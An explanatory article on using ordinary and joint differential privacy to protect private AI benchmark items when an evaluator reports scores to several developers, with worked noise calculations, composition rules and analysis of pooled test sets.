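# Joint differential privacy and sharing private AI test results with several developers

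## What does an evaluator with a private test set need to keep secret?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in its data. Computer scientists developed it in the 2000s so that holders of medical or financial records could publish statistics without exposing the people in them. Joint differential privacy is a weaker form that comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to set rules for people with private information. It suits cases where several participants each submit an input and receive a result. A participant's input may freely affect their own result, but it must have very little effect on what all the others receive.

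Testing AI models can look like such a case. An independent evaluator owns a set of questions with answer keys (the test items) and does not publish them. Several developers, which may be companies or research groups, each submit a model. The evaluator runs every model on the same items and sends out reports, which may include a score, a rank or a breakdown by topic. Developers want detail, but almost any detail reveals some information about the items. Demand for outside testing is growing. Six US companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post that month.

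### Why evaluators hide items, and what it costs

Language models learn from much of the public internet. If a test and its answers are online, a model may have trained on them, and its score then partly measures recall. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, repeats this early warning.

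OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more thorough check. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns, looking for knowledge that the questions had not supplied. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and called for more privately written tests.

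The benefit of keeping test items private is open to dispute. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too close together to rank them. Nearly half were saturated, and private test sets did no better than public ones. This is weak evidence against hiding items, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also a different problem from inflated scores, since even a perfectly secret test saturates once models can do everything in it. Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated.

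When a test set is secret, outsiders cannot repeat the test or check it for mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is public, so OpenAI could have engineers review 138 of the benchmark's hardest tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely private, so its users depend on its maker, Epoch AI, to find the errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

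FrontierMath also shows how secrecy strains trust, because a test can be hidden from the public and most developers but open to one of the companies it ranks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. In a reply under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

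Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's content secret and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that turns item results into a score. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure, along with the evidence that it does measure it. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American college admission test. It keeps live questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Publishing the design does not remove every conflict of interest, though. Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also supplies training data to clients, and Truong and colleagues worry that patterns in that data may overlap with patterns in the tests.

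They also describe the positions on either side of their own. Advocates of full openness argue that hiding anything favours insiders, and that evaluators should deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Advocates of full secrecy treat reproducibility as secondary. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) lean towards secrecy. They would give up reproducible results before robust ones, and they want repeatable procedures to replace fixed tests.

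Evaluators in 2026 mostly publish some information and keep the rest secret. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and by default reports scores on the private ones. ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. Its maker, ARC Prize, recognises a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden test set, but documents its method and has an academic panel validate it. One version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 "semi-private" tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that these carry some risk of leakage because they have been sent through commercial APIs (the interfaces through which outsiders send prompts to a developer's model).

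### The secrets and the ways out

An evaluator in this position has several things to protect, and they do not all belong to the evaluator.

- The text of the items. A developer that has the questions can pay experts to answer them and train on the result.
- The answer key. A developer may have the questions and still lack the official answers, and a report that marks each response right or wrong goes a long way towards supplying them.
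- The choice of items. If the items come from a known pool, such as old examinations or public code repositories, their text is no secret at all. Only the selection is.
- The developers' models, including unreleased versions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments because both sides have something to hide.
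- Each developer's results. A competitor would like to know where an unreleased model fails.

The least obvious way for the items to leak is through the report itself. Suppose a model answers 412 of 500 items correctly. The evaluator then retires one item and republishes the score over the remaining 499. If the new score is 82.36%, the model got the retired item right; if it is 82.57%, the model got it wrong. Readers can therefore work out one entry of the marked answer sheet, although the evaluator published only averages. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, warns of the same problem in medical surveys. He also cites Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim's result that an attacker with enough approximate statistics about a dataset can rebuild almost all of it. Sharing results with several developers increases the risk because they can compare reports. Truong and colleagues point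 to research on hidden scoring rules in which participants pool their outcomes to infer the rule, and suggest that developers could do the same with a fixed private test.

Test questions can also leak through prompts. To test a model behind an API, the evaluator has to send the full text of each question to the developer's machines. Sculley and colleagues would count a test as leaked once its questions have been sent.

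The evaluator's own staff and systems can also leak the test set. Sculley and colleagues describe leaks from more than a decade of contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, and most were accidents. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found and used a research paper that had already described the test data with summary statistics and a graph. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgot to reset the timestamps, which gave away the answers.

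Differential privacy limits only what the published results reveal. It assumes that a trusted curator keeps the data itself safe. Vadhan explains that cryptographic tools can ensure that nothing leaks except the output of a computation, but that they don't help if the output already reveals too much.

### Differential privacy

The simplest example is randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads, the respondent tells the truth. On tails, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will say it with probability 1/4. A "yes" is only three times as likely from the first person as from the second, so it doesn't prove that someone's true answer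 is yes. Over many people the coin flips average out. If a share p would truthfully answer yes, the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 + p/2, so the researcher can estimate p from the replies.

That factor of three is the privacy guarantee, and the general definition puts a limit on the same kind of ratio. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

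Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ.

In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero. For a private test set, the natural record is one test item. Item-level differential privacy then means that any given report would have been almost as likely if the evaluator had replaced any one question with a different one.

δ is an allowance for failure, and it must be far below one divided by the number of records. An evaluator who picks one of 500 items at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/500, because any given item has only a 1 in 500 chance of being published. Vadhan uses a similar example to show why δ must be so small.

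To apply the definition to a test score, the evaluator first finds the score's sensitivity, the most it can change when one item changes. Accuracy on n items is the number of correct answers divided by n. Replacing one item changes that number by at most one, so the sensitivity is 1/n. Under the Laplace mechanism, the evaluator then publishes the true score plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve centred at zero whose height at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/σ). The scale σ is the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1/(εn).

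This holds because swapping an item moves the true score by at most 1/n. For the published number to stay the same, the noise must shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. A shift of at most 1/n changes the height of the noise curve by a factor of at most e^((1/n)/σ), which equals e^ε.

With 500 items and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.2 percentage points and stays within 0.6 points 95% of the time. The two possible scores after one item was retired, 82.36% and 82.57%, were 0.2 points apart. With independent noise of this size on both reports, subtracting one from the other no longer shows for certain whether the model got the retired item right.

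The bound holds even if the observer knows the scoring formula and the exact noise distribution, as long as the random draws stay secret. Truong and colleagues would keep the scoring formula private as part of the content, but an evaluator that adds Laplace noise can publish the formula without weakening the bound.

Later processing cannot undo the protection, as long as nobody goes back to the test items. The evaluator can round the noisy score, convert it to a rank or compare it with a pass mark, and a developer can run any analysis on it. But if the evaluator attaches a sample question to the report to illustrate a typical failure, that is a new disclosure that the noise does not cover.

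The parameter ε limits how much one report can change an observer's odds that a particular question is in the test set. When δ is zero, the report can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, even if the observer already knows all the other items.

| ε | Odds grow by at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most | A 1% suspicion becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
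| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60% |

At ε = 0.1, a value Vadhan gives as typical, the observer learns almost nothing about the question. At ε = 1, the report may be real evidence, though far from proof. At ε = 5, the guarantee still formally holds, but it allows the report to make an unlikely hypothesis more likely than not.

These limits apply to single items, so a report can still reveal facts about the test set as a whole. Vadhan gives the example of a differentially private study that reveals a link between smoking and lung cancer. Anyone who knows that a certain person smokes can then draw a conclusion about that person, whether or not the person took part. A developer may likewise learn from a report that its model is weak at organic chemistry, and presumably wants the report for that kind of information. Protection is also weaker when items resemble one another. For a group of k items,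 ε grows to kε, so an evaluator who writes ten variants of one problem and sets ε at 0.1 per item has protected the underlying problem only at ε = 1.

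## What does joint differential privacy promise, and whose secrets does it protect?

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict when each participant gets their own result, because a useful result has to reflect that participant's input. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013) proposed joint differential privacy in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* to avoid this problem in game theory.

### Advice to the players of a large game

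They considered games with many players, each of whom knows something the others don't, as a driver knows their own destination. A mediator collects this information from anyone willing to share it and suggests an action to each of them, as a navigation app suggests routes. The mediator can't force or pay anyone to take part or follow the advice. The suggestions should form a correlated equilibrium, which means no player expects to do better by ignoring their suggestion while everyone else follows theirs.

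People may not want to take part even if the mediator finds an equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a crowd choosing between the beach and the mountains. Everyone likes company, but some people prefer the beach and others the mountains. If everyone goes to the beach, each beach lover gets a payoff of 10 and each mountain lover gets 5. If everyone goes to the mountains, the payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria. Suppose a perverse mediator sends everyone wherever the minority would like to go. If mountain lovers have a bare majority, everyone goes to the beach. But a single mountain lover who refuses to state a preference can make mountain lovers the minority in the mediator's count. The crowd then goes to the mountains, and that person's payoff roughly doubles.

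In this game, one person's report can redirect the whole crowd, even though where that person goes hardly matters to anyone else. To prevent this, the mediator has to make sure each report has little influence on the other players' suggestions. Ordinary differential privacy would do that, but it would also limit a report's influence on the reporter's own suggestion, so a driver bound for the airport would get almost the same advice as one bound for the football stadium.

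*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) proves that ordinary differential privacy forces poor allocations even in a very easy problem. Each buyer wants one of two goods, and there is plenty of both. Let p be the chance that a buyer receives the good they want, whichever it is. If the buyer's preference switches, the chance of receiving the old favourite must fall from p to 1 − p. Ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0 requires p ≤ e^ε(1 − p), so p can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1, while assigning the goods by coin toss would satisfy about half the buyers. Joint differential privacy permits the sensible solution, which is to give each buyer the good they asked for and tell nobody else.

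Researchers still use the joint form for the same reason. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) applies it to aid programmes, where a decision to help someone has to depend on how badly off that person is. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions to take. The actions shown to a user may depend directly on that user's data, so the full output cannot meet the ordinary guarantee.

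### The definition and its condition

Suppose k participants submit inputs x₁, …, x_k, and a randomised procedure M sends a result to each of them. Write M(x)₋ᵢ for the bundle of results that go to everyone except participant i. M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every participant i, every two collections of inputs x and x′ that differ only in i's input, and every set T of possible results for the others,

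Pr[M(x)₋ᵢ ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′)₋ᵢ ∈ T] + δ.

The only difference from the ordinary definition is that i's own result is missing from both sides, which leaves it unrestricted.

The inequality applies to the whole bundle of results that the other participants receive, so it holds even if they all meet and compare them. Checking each result separately would not be enough. Suppose participant A's secret is a single bit, 0 or 1. The mediator tosses a coin, tells B the outcome, and tells C whether the outcome matches A's bit. The toss doesn't depend on A's bit, and C hears "yes" half the time whatever the bit is, so neither B nor C learns anything about it alone. If they compare what they were told, they can work out the bit for certain.

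Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning*, study a weaker guarantee that protects only against an observer who sees a single result. The coin trick satisfies it perfectly. They show that it can need much less noise than the joint guarantee, and they recommend it where an attacker could realistically see only a few people's results. A handful of developers who take the same test don't fit that assumption well, because they can easily compare reports.

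Joint differential privacy protects a participant against coalitions only if that participant keeps their own result private, a condition Kearns and colleagues state alongside the definition. A driver who posts their suggested route online reveals their destination, and adding noise to the other drivers' routes can't prevent that.

The definition protects only the participants' inputs, and this limit matters more for testing. Whatever the mediator already knows, such as a road map or a list of prices, is part of the procedure M. It stays the same on both sides of the inequality, so M can reveal it in full.

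The original definition describes a procedure that runs once, but evaluators receive submissions one after another, and developers react to what they hear. *On Differentially Private Online Predictions* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) defines an interactive version for such processes. The paper shows that this version keeps suitable forms of three properties of ordinary differential privacy: privacy losses add up in a controlled way, protection weakens gradually for larger groups of records, and later processing cannot undo the protection.

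### The billboard lemma

In most procedures with this guarantee, the mediator posts a message that everyone can read, and each participant combines it with their own data. Let B be an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure that takes everyone's inputs and produces a public message b. Let participant i's result be fᵢ(xᵢ, b), where xᵢ is i's own input and fᵢ may be any function. Hsu and colleagues prove that the procedure that sends each participant their own result is then (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private.

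The proof is short.

1. Pick a participant i and change only that participant's input, so that x becomes x′. Pick any set T of possible results for the others.
2. Let S be the set of messages b that would give the others results in T. Their results depend only on b and their own inputs, and their inputs have not changed. S is therefore the same set under x and x′.
3. The others' results fall in T exactly when the message falls in S. Since B is differentially private, Pr[B(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B(x′) ∈ S] + δ.
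4. This is the inequality in the definition of joint differential privacy, which completes the proof.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives a version of the same proof that makes the reason clearer. Whatever the other participants do with the message is later processing that doesn't use participant i's data again.

Hsu and colleagues use the lemma to allocate scarce goods. Their procedure simulates an auction in which buyers take turns bidding for the good they like best at current prices, and each good's price rises after it receives a certain number of bids. The billboard shows noisy counts of the bids. A buyer who knows the price history and their own preferences can work out which good they get. Nobody pays these prices, which only coordinate the buyers. Because of the noise, slightly too many buyers may believe they have won a good, so the procedure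 holds some copies in reserve.

The method works only if there are enough copies of each good, because a buyer who misses out on the last copy learns that somebody else wanted it. Hsu and colleagues prove that when copies are very scarce, even joint differential privacy rules out a nearly optimal allocation.

They prefer billboards partly because the mediator needs no secure channel to send results. They left open how much a mediator could gain by sending separate private results. Aliakbarpour and colleagues later found a problem in which the gain is large. Each of t people has a list of d values and wants to know the group's average for one position in the list, without revealing which one. A billboard can't depend on the secret choices, so it has to carry usable averages for nearly all d positions, while a mediator who replies privately has to compute only t averages.

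When d is much larger than t, the squared error from noise is proportional to d/(ε²t²) with a billboard and to 1/(ε²t) with private replies. With t = 100 people and d = 10,000 positions, private replies would cut the typical error from noise by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. An evaluator with very many topic scores might get a similar reduction if each developer confidentially asked for one score. If the requests are not confidential, the evaluator can post only the few scores that developers asked for.

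### Developers as the participants

To apply the guarantee to AI testing, the evaluator must decide who the participants are and what their inputs are. Most naturally, the developers are the participants, their submissions are the inputs, and the reports they receive are the results. The private test set is then part of the evaluator's procedure, like the road map in the navigation example.

Suppose the evaluator sends the complete test set, with answer keys, to every developer. If one developer submits a different model, the others still receive exactly the same material, so for any set T, the two probabilities in the definition are either both 1 or both 0. The procedure is therefore jointly differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest possible level, even though it reveals every test item. The evaluator could also send each developer its own marked answers without weakening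 this guarantee, because the definition does not restrict how a developer's output depends on its own submission or on the test set.

On this reading, the guarantee instead keeps each developer's submissions secret from the other developers. It also limits rankings, because a new model that takes first place pushes the previous leader down to second.

### The test set as an input

To protect the items, the evaluator has to treat them as somebody's input. It can, for example, count itself as a participant whose input is the whole test set. The developers are then the "others", and the reports they receive must look nearly the same whichever test set the evaluator uses.

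This protects the items by making the scores useless. Suppose a model would score 0.9 on one test set and 0.1 on another, and let Y and Y′ be its reported scores under the first and second sets. Assume that both reports lie between 0 and 1 and that δ = 0. The guarantee then requires Pr[Y > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y′ > t] for every threshold t. The average of Y equals the area under the curve of Pr[Y > t] from t = 0 to t = 1, and the same holds for Y′, so the average of Y is at most e^ε times the average of Y′. If the reports are right on average, then 0.9 ≤ e^ε × 0.1, so ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

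At ε = 2.2, a single report can raise a reader's confidence about which of the two test sets the evaluator used from 50% to 90%. If a model would answer every question in one set and none in the other, no finite ε is large enough to bound what the report reveals.

An evaluator who chooses a small ε has to give up accuracy. The same inequality applies to 1 − Y, the share of items reported wrong. Combining the two inequalities shows that the average reports under the two sets can differ by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1, the limit is 5 percentage points, although the true scores are 80 points apart.

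Letting reports go below 0 or above 1 removes the ln 9 bound but doesn't help in practice. Swapping the whole test set can move a score from 0 to 1, so the score's sensitivity is 1. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, reports would be right on average, but the noise scale would be 100 percentage points.

A score depends on the whole test set, so no procedure can report it accurately and also hide which test set it came from. Hiding any single item is a much more modest aim. Suppose each item is a participant that submits its text and answer key as input and receives no result, while the developers still receive the reports. When one item changes, the results for "everyone else" are all the reports the evaluator sends out. The joint definition then exempts nothing, so its inequality becomes the one for ordinary item-level differential privacy.

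For an evaluator who owns all the test items, joint differential privacy is therefore either too weak to protect those items, too strong to allow a useful score, or the same as ordinary differential privacy.

### A test set that developers pool

The joint form becomes useful when the developers supply the test items. Suppose five developers each write 200 items and give them to an evaluator, who tests models on all 1,000. Each developer wants to hide its items from the other four, but is allowed to know everything about its own.

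In *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) study a similar arrangement, in which companies or other data owners train models together. Each owner has some model parameters of its own, and all owners share the rest. The method adds noise only to updates of the shared parameters. Each owner trains its private parameters on its own data without noise, since nobody else sees the result.

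For a pooled test, the evaluator can post a noisy total on the billboard. Suppose a model answers 710 of the 1,000 items correctly, and the evaluator posts 711 after adding noise. The evaluator also privately tells developer A which of A's own 200 items the model got right. If the model got 150 of them right, A can subtract 150 from 711 to estimate that it got 561 of the other 800, or 70.1%. By the billboard lemma, this causes no privacy loss for the other developers' items beyond the loss from posting the total.

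Under ordinary item-level differential privacy, the evaluator could not send A that marked sheet, because the sheet depends heavily on single items. Receiving it helps A only modestly if the model is A's own, since A could have run the model on its own items itself. It helps more if the model is a competitor's, but then A also learns about that model, and preventing this would take a separate guarantee. A must keep the sheet private, or it loses the protection for its own items.

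The amount of noise the total needs depends on what the evaluator promises to hide. Replacing one item changes the pooled accuracy by at most 1/1000, while replacing a developer's whole contribution can change it by 200/1000, or 1/5. Huang and colleagues also use a level in between, which protects all of one user's records within an owner's data. In a test set, that user might be an expert who wrote 20 of a developer's items.

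| What the evaluator hides | Sensitivity | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Noise stays within this range 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1/1000 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| One expert's 20 items | 1/50 | 2 points | 6 points |
| One developer's 200 items | 1/5 | 20 points | 60 points |

These figures are for a single published score, and further scores on the same items add to the privacy loss. Hiding one item adds little noise to the score, but hiding a developer's whole contribution adds too much for the score to be useful, because each developer supplies a fifth of the test. With 100 developers supplying 200 items each, a contribution would have a sensitivity of 1/100 and the noise scale would fall to 1 point.

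Which of these promises a developer needs depends on what it wants to keep secret. If it worries about a competitor learning of a particular question, protection for single items is enough. If its choice of topics would reveal something about its plans, it needs protection for its whole contribution, and five developers are too few for that.

Pooling also lets each developer train on the fifth of the test it wrote, which a privacy guarantee does not prevent. The evaluator could score each model only on the 800 items that other developers wrote, which raises the sensitivity for one item to 1/800. But then each developer's models would be scored on a slightly different test.

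### Whether it pays to join

Kearns and colleagues invented joint differential privacy to give people a reason to take part, so their result might seem a good argument for developers to join a pool. The result assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that the mediator's procedure is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private, and that its suggestions form a correlated equilibrium up to an error α, meaning that no player can gain more than α on average by departing from their suggestion. Under these assumptions, if everyone else joins and follows their suggestions, no player can gain more than ε + δ + α by doing anything different.

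The proof in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* covers two ways a player might deviate. A player who joins and then ignores the advice gains at most α, by assumption. A player who stays out chooses an action alone, and the mediator calculates everyone's suggestions without that player's information. Joint differential privacy ensures that the other players' suggestions hardly change as a result. Since no payoff exceeds 1, that change is worth at most ε + δ to the player who stayed out. They might also gain up to α from their choice of action, so they gain at most α + ε + δ in total.

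The theorem covers players who stay out but not those who lie. The 2013 model assumes that the mediator can check what players report. In the 2015 paper, Kearns and colleagues show with a small example that joint differential privacy alone does not make honesty the best strategy. Player 1 doesn't care what happens. Player 2 is sociable, and gets ½ for going to the beach plus 1 for ending up in the same place as player 1. The mediator tosses a coin to decide where to send player 1. If player 2 claims to be sociable, the mediator suggests the beach. If player 2 claims to be antisocial, the mediator suggests whichever place player 1 is not going to.

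An honest player 2 goes to the beach and meets player 1 half the time, for an average payoff of 1. A dishonest player 2 claims to be antisocial and does the opposite of what the mediator suggests, always meeting player 1 and being at the beach half the time, for an average of 1¼. Player 1's suggestion is a coin toss whatever player 2 reports, so the scheme is jointly private with ε = 0. The liar gains through their own result, which the definition doesn't restrict. In a pooled test, a developer could lie by contributing items it knows its model answers well, so the evaluator would have to vet contributions.

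The size of α is a more basic difficulty. Kearns and colleagues can make it small only in large games, where there are many players and each player's action has little effect on anyone else's payoff. If that effect is at most 1/n in a game with n players and k possible actions, their efficient method has a total error of order k^(3/4)/n^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. With five players and two actions, this expression is already about 1.1. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so nobody could gain more than 1 anyway, and the bound is uninformative.

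The constants make it far worse. With ε = 1, δ = one in a million and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in Kearns and colleagues' proof gives α of about 119 for five players. α falls to 1 only with more than 180,000 players. A better method could improve on these numbers, but only up to a point, because they also prove that under joint differential privacy the error in the equilibrium cannot in general shrink much faster than 1/√n.

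*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to mediators who cannot check reports. It covers games where each player's payoff depends on their own action and a few totals over everyone's actions. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors, so this too is a result for large populations.

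For a pooled test set, the ε term alone would make the bound uninformative, even if α were zero. A developer that stays out withdraws all 200 of its items, so the relevant ε is the one for its whole contribution. An evaluator who protects single items at ε = 0.1 protects a contribution of 200 items only at ε = 20. Lowering the ε for the whole contribution to 0.1 would require noise with a scale of 200 percentage points.

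## How much noise hides one test item in a published score?

An evaluator that owns all its test items can protect them with ordinary item-level differential privacy, by adding noise to every score it publishes. If the scores have no noise, a developer can build a submission whose accuracy depends on a secret.

*Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a published score can reveal a private fact. An organisation with private data invites outsiders to submit fraud detectors, runs them on the data and publishes their accuracy. An attacker wants to know one yes-or-no fact, such as whether two accounts have dealt with each other. The attacker submits a program that looks up the fact, then runs a good fraud detector if the answer is yes or labels accounts at random if it is no. If the published accuracy is high, the attacker can infer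 that the answer is yes.

Goldberg and colleagues simulated this attack on a face recognition test run by NIST, the US standards agency. In the real test, programs search a private gallery of images, including mugshots and visa photos, for the person in a new picture. To find out whether Bob is in the gallery, the attacker's program searches for him first, then does the rest of the test well if it finds him and badly if it doesn't. The simulation used public photos of celebrities and an open-source recognition model. The attack correctly identified 98% of the people who were in the gallery and made no false matches. It reveals only that a person is in the gallery. They told NIST, which has taken steps to make the weakness harder to exploit.

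That program could access the whole gallery at once. A language model usually gets test items one at a time, but exact scores can still reveal whether an item is in the test set. Suppose a developer suspects that a certain question is among an evaluator's 1,000 items. It submits two versions of a model that behave identically except that only one answers this question correctly. The two scores differ by 0.1 percentage points if the question is in the test set and are equal if it isn't.

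### One score on 1,000 items

At ε = 1, one report on 1,000 items needs Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1 points, which has a standard deviation of 0.14 points.

This noise barely reduces the score's accuracy, because the score is already an estimate based on a sample of 1,000 items from all the questions the evaluator could have asked. If a model would answer 70% of all those questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or about 1.449 percentage points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the noise raises the total error only to 1.456 points. At the stricter ε = 0.1, the noise is about as large as the sampling error, and the total rises to 2.0 points.

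Noise does more harm when readers compare two models. If both models take the same items, they tend to get the same ones wrong, and much of the sampling error cancels out. Suppose one model scores 70% and the other 72%, and exactly one model is right on 100 of the items. The standard error of the gap is then about 1 point, against 2 points if they had taken separate tests. The noise added to the two reports is independent, so it doesn't cancel. If the reports share a total ε of 1, the noise adds an error of 0.4 points to the gap. At a total of 0.1, it adds 4 points, which is twice the gap.

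The evaluator also has to calculate its error bars from the noisy score. If it published the exact standard error, anyone could set that equal to √(p(1 − p)/n) and narrow the exact score to two candidates, p and 1 − p.

### Several reports on the same items

If an evaluator published the same score 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and cut the noise tenfold. Each new report therefore uses up part of the privacy budget, the total ε the evaluator allows for the test set.

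The simplest accounting rule is basic composition: k reports at ε₀ each have a total ε of at most kε₀. The noise in each report is independent, so the probability of a series of reports is the product of their separate probabilities. Replacing one item multiplies each probability by at most e^ε₀, and the product by at most e^(kε₀). To stay within a total of ε = 1, the evaluator has to set ε₀ to 1/k, so the Laplace noise in each report grows in proportion to k. With 100 reports on 1,000 items, each would need a noise scale of 10 points.

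Basic composition allows for the worst case, in which every report gives evidence in the same direction. In practice, some reports give evidence that an item is in the set and others that it isn't, and much of this evidence cancels out. Vadhan shows that if the evaluator accepts a small δ, the total ε over k reports grows roughly with √k. This holds even if developers choose later submissions after seeing earlier reports, although such choices can make the scores misleading.

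The √k rule is easiest to apply with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, track privacy with a single number, ρ. They define the privacy loss Z as the natural logarithm of the ratio between a report's probability under one test set and its probability under another that differs in one item. Differential privacy with δ = 0 requires that Z never exceed ε. Zero-concentrated differential privacy instead requires the average of e^((α−1)Z) to be at most e^((α−1)αρ) for every α > 1. Roughly, this means that Z behaves like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so large losses are possible but very unlikely.

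The noise calculation has three steps.

1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to a score with sensitivity Δ, gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
2. The ρ values of successive reports add up, so k reports have a total of kΔ²/(2σ²).
3. A total of ρ guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ above zero.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the third step allows a total ρ of about 0.0175. The first two steps then give σ ≈ 5.35 × Δ × √k. The table compares this with Laplace noise under basic composition, showing standard deviations in percentage points for a total of ε = 1.

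| Reports | Laplace, 1,000 items | Gaussian, 1,000 items | Laplace, 100 items | Gaussian, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.535 | 1.4 | 5.35 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.69 | 14 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 14 | 5.35 | 141 | 53.5 |
| Sampling error at 70% accuracy | 1.45 | 1.45 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Laplace noise is smaller for up to 14 reports and needs no δ. For 15 or more, Gaussian noise is smaller. The formula in step 3 slightly overstates the Gaussian noise needed. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) gives an exact condition that lowers the multiplier from 5.35 to about 4.2, which makes Gaussian noise smaller for nine or more reports. An evaluator that mixes several kinds of noise could instead use Gaussian differential privacy, another accounting system. Chen and Pandey (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, show that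 converting each report's ρ before adding gives a tighter total than adding first.

Larger test sets can support many more reports, because the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of items, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to its square root. At 70% accuracy and the privacy level in the table, Gaussian noise is as large as the sampling error when there is about one report for every 136 items, or 7 reports for 1,000 items and 73 for 10,000. These totals cover all developers who might share their scores with each other, so the 100-report row applies to five developers with 20 submissions each.

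A 100-item test set can support one report, or perhaps two or three with Laplace noise. By the tenth report, the noise is about three times the sampling error. The table's 4.6-point sampling error is only a rough guide, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

### A breakdown by topic

Developers would rather have a score for each topic than a single total. Suppose the 1,000 items fall into 20 topics of 50 items each. Each topic score has a sensitivity of 1/50, or 2 points. If the evaluator treats the 20 scores as separate reports under basic composition, each needs Laplace noise with a scale of 40 points.

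The evaluator can add much less noise if every item belongs to exactly one topic and it makes the number of items per topic public. The guarantee then only has to cover replacing an item with another on the same topic, which affects one of the 20 scores. The evaluator can publish the whole breakdown at ε = 1 with a noise scale of 2 points per topic. The noise in each topic score then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with a sampling error of 6.5 points at 70% accuracy. Readers can average the topic scores to get the overall score without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.63 points, compared with 0.14 for an overall score published on its own.

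The saving is smaller if the evaluator also wants to hide which topic an item belongs to. Replacing an item can then change the number of correct answers in two topics, so the noise has to double. If one item can count towards three topics, the noise has to triple.

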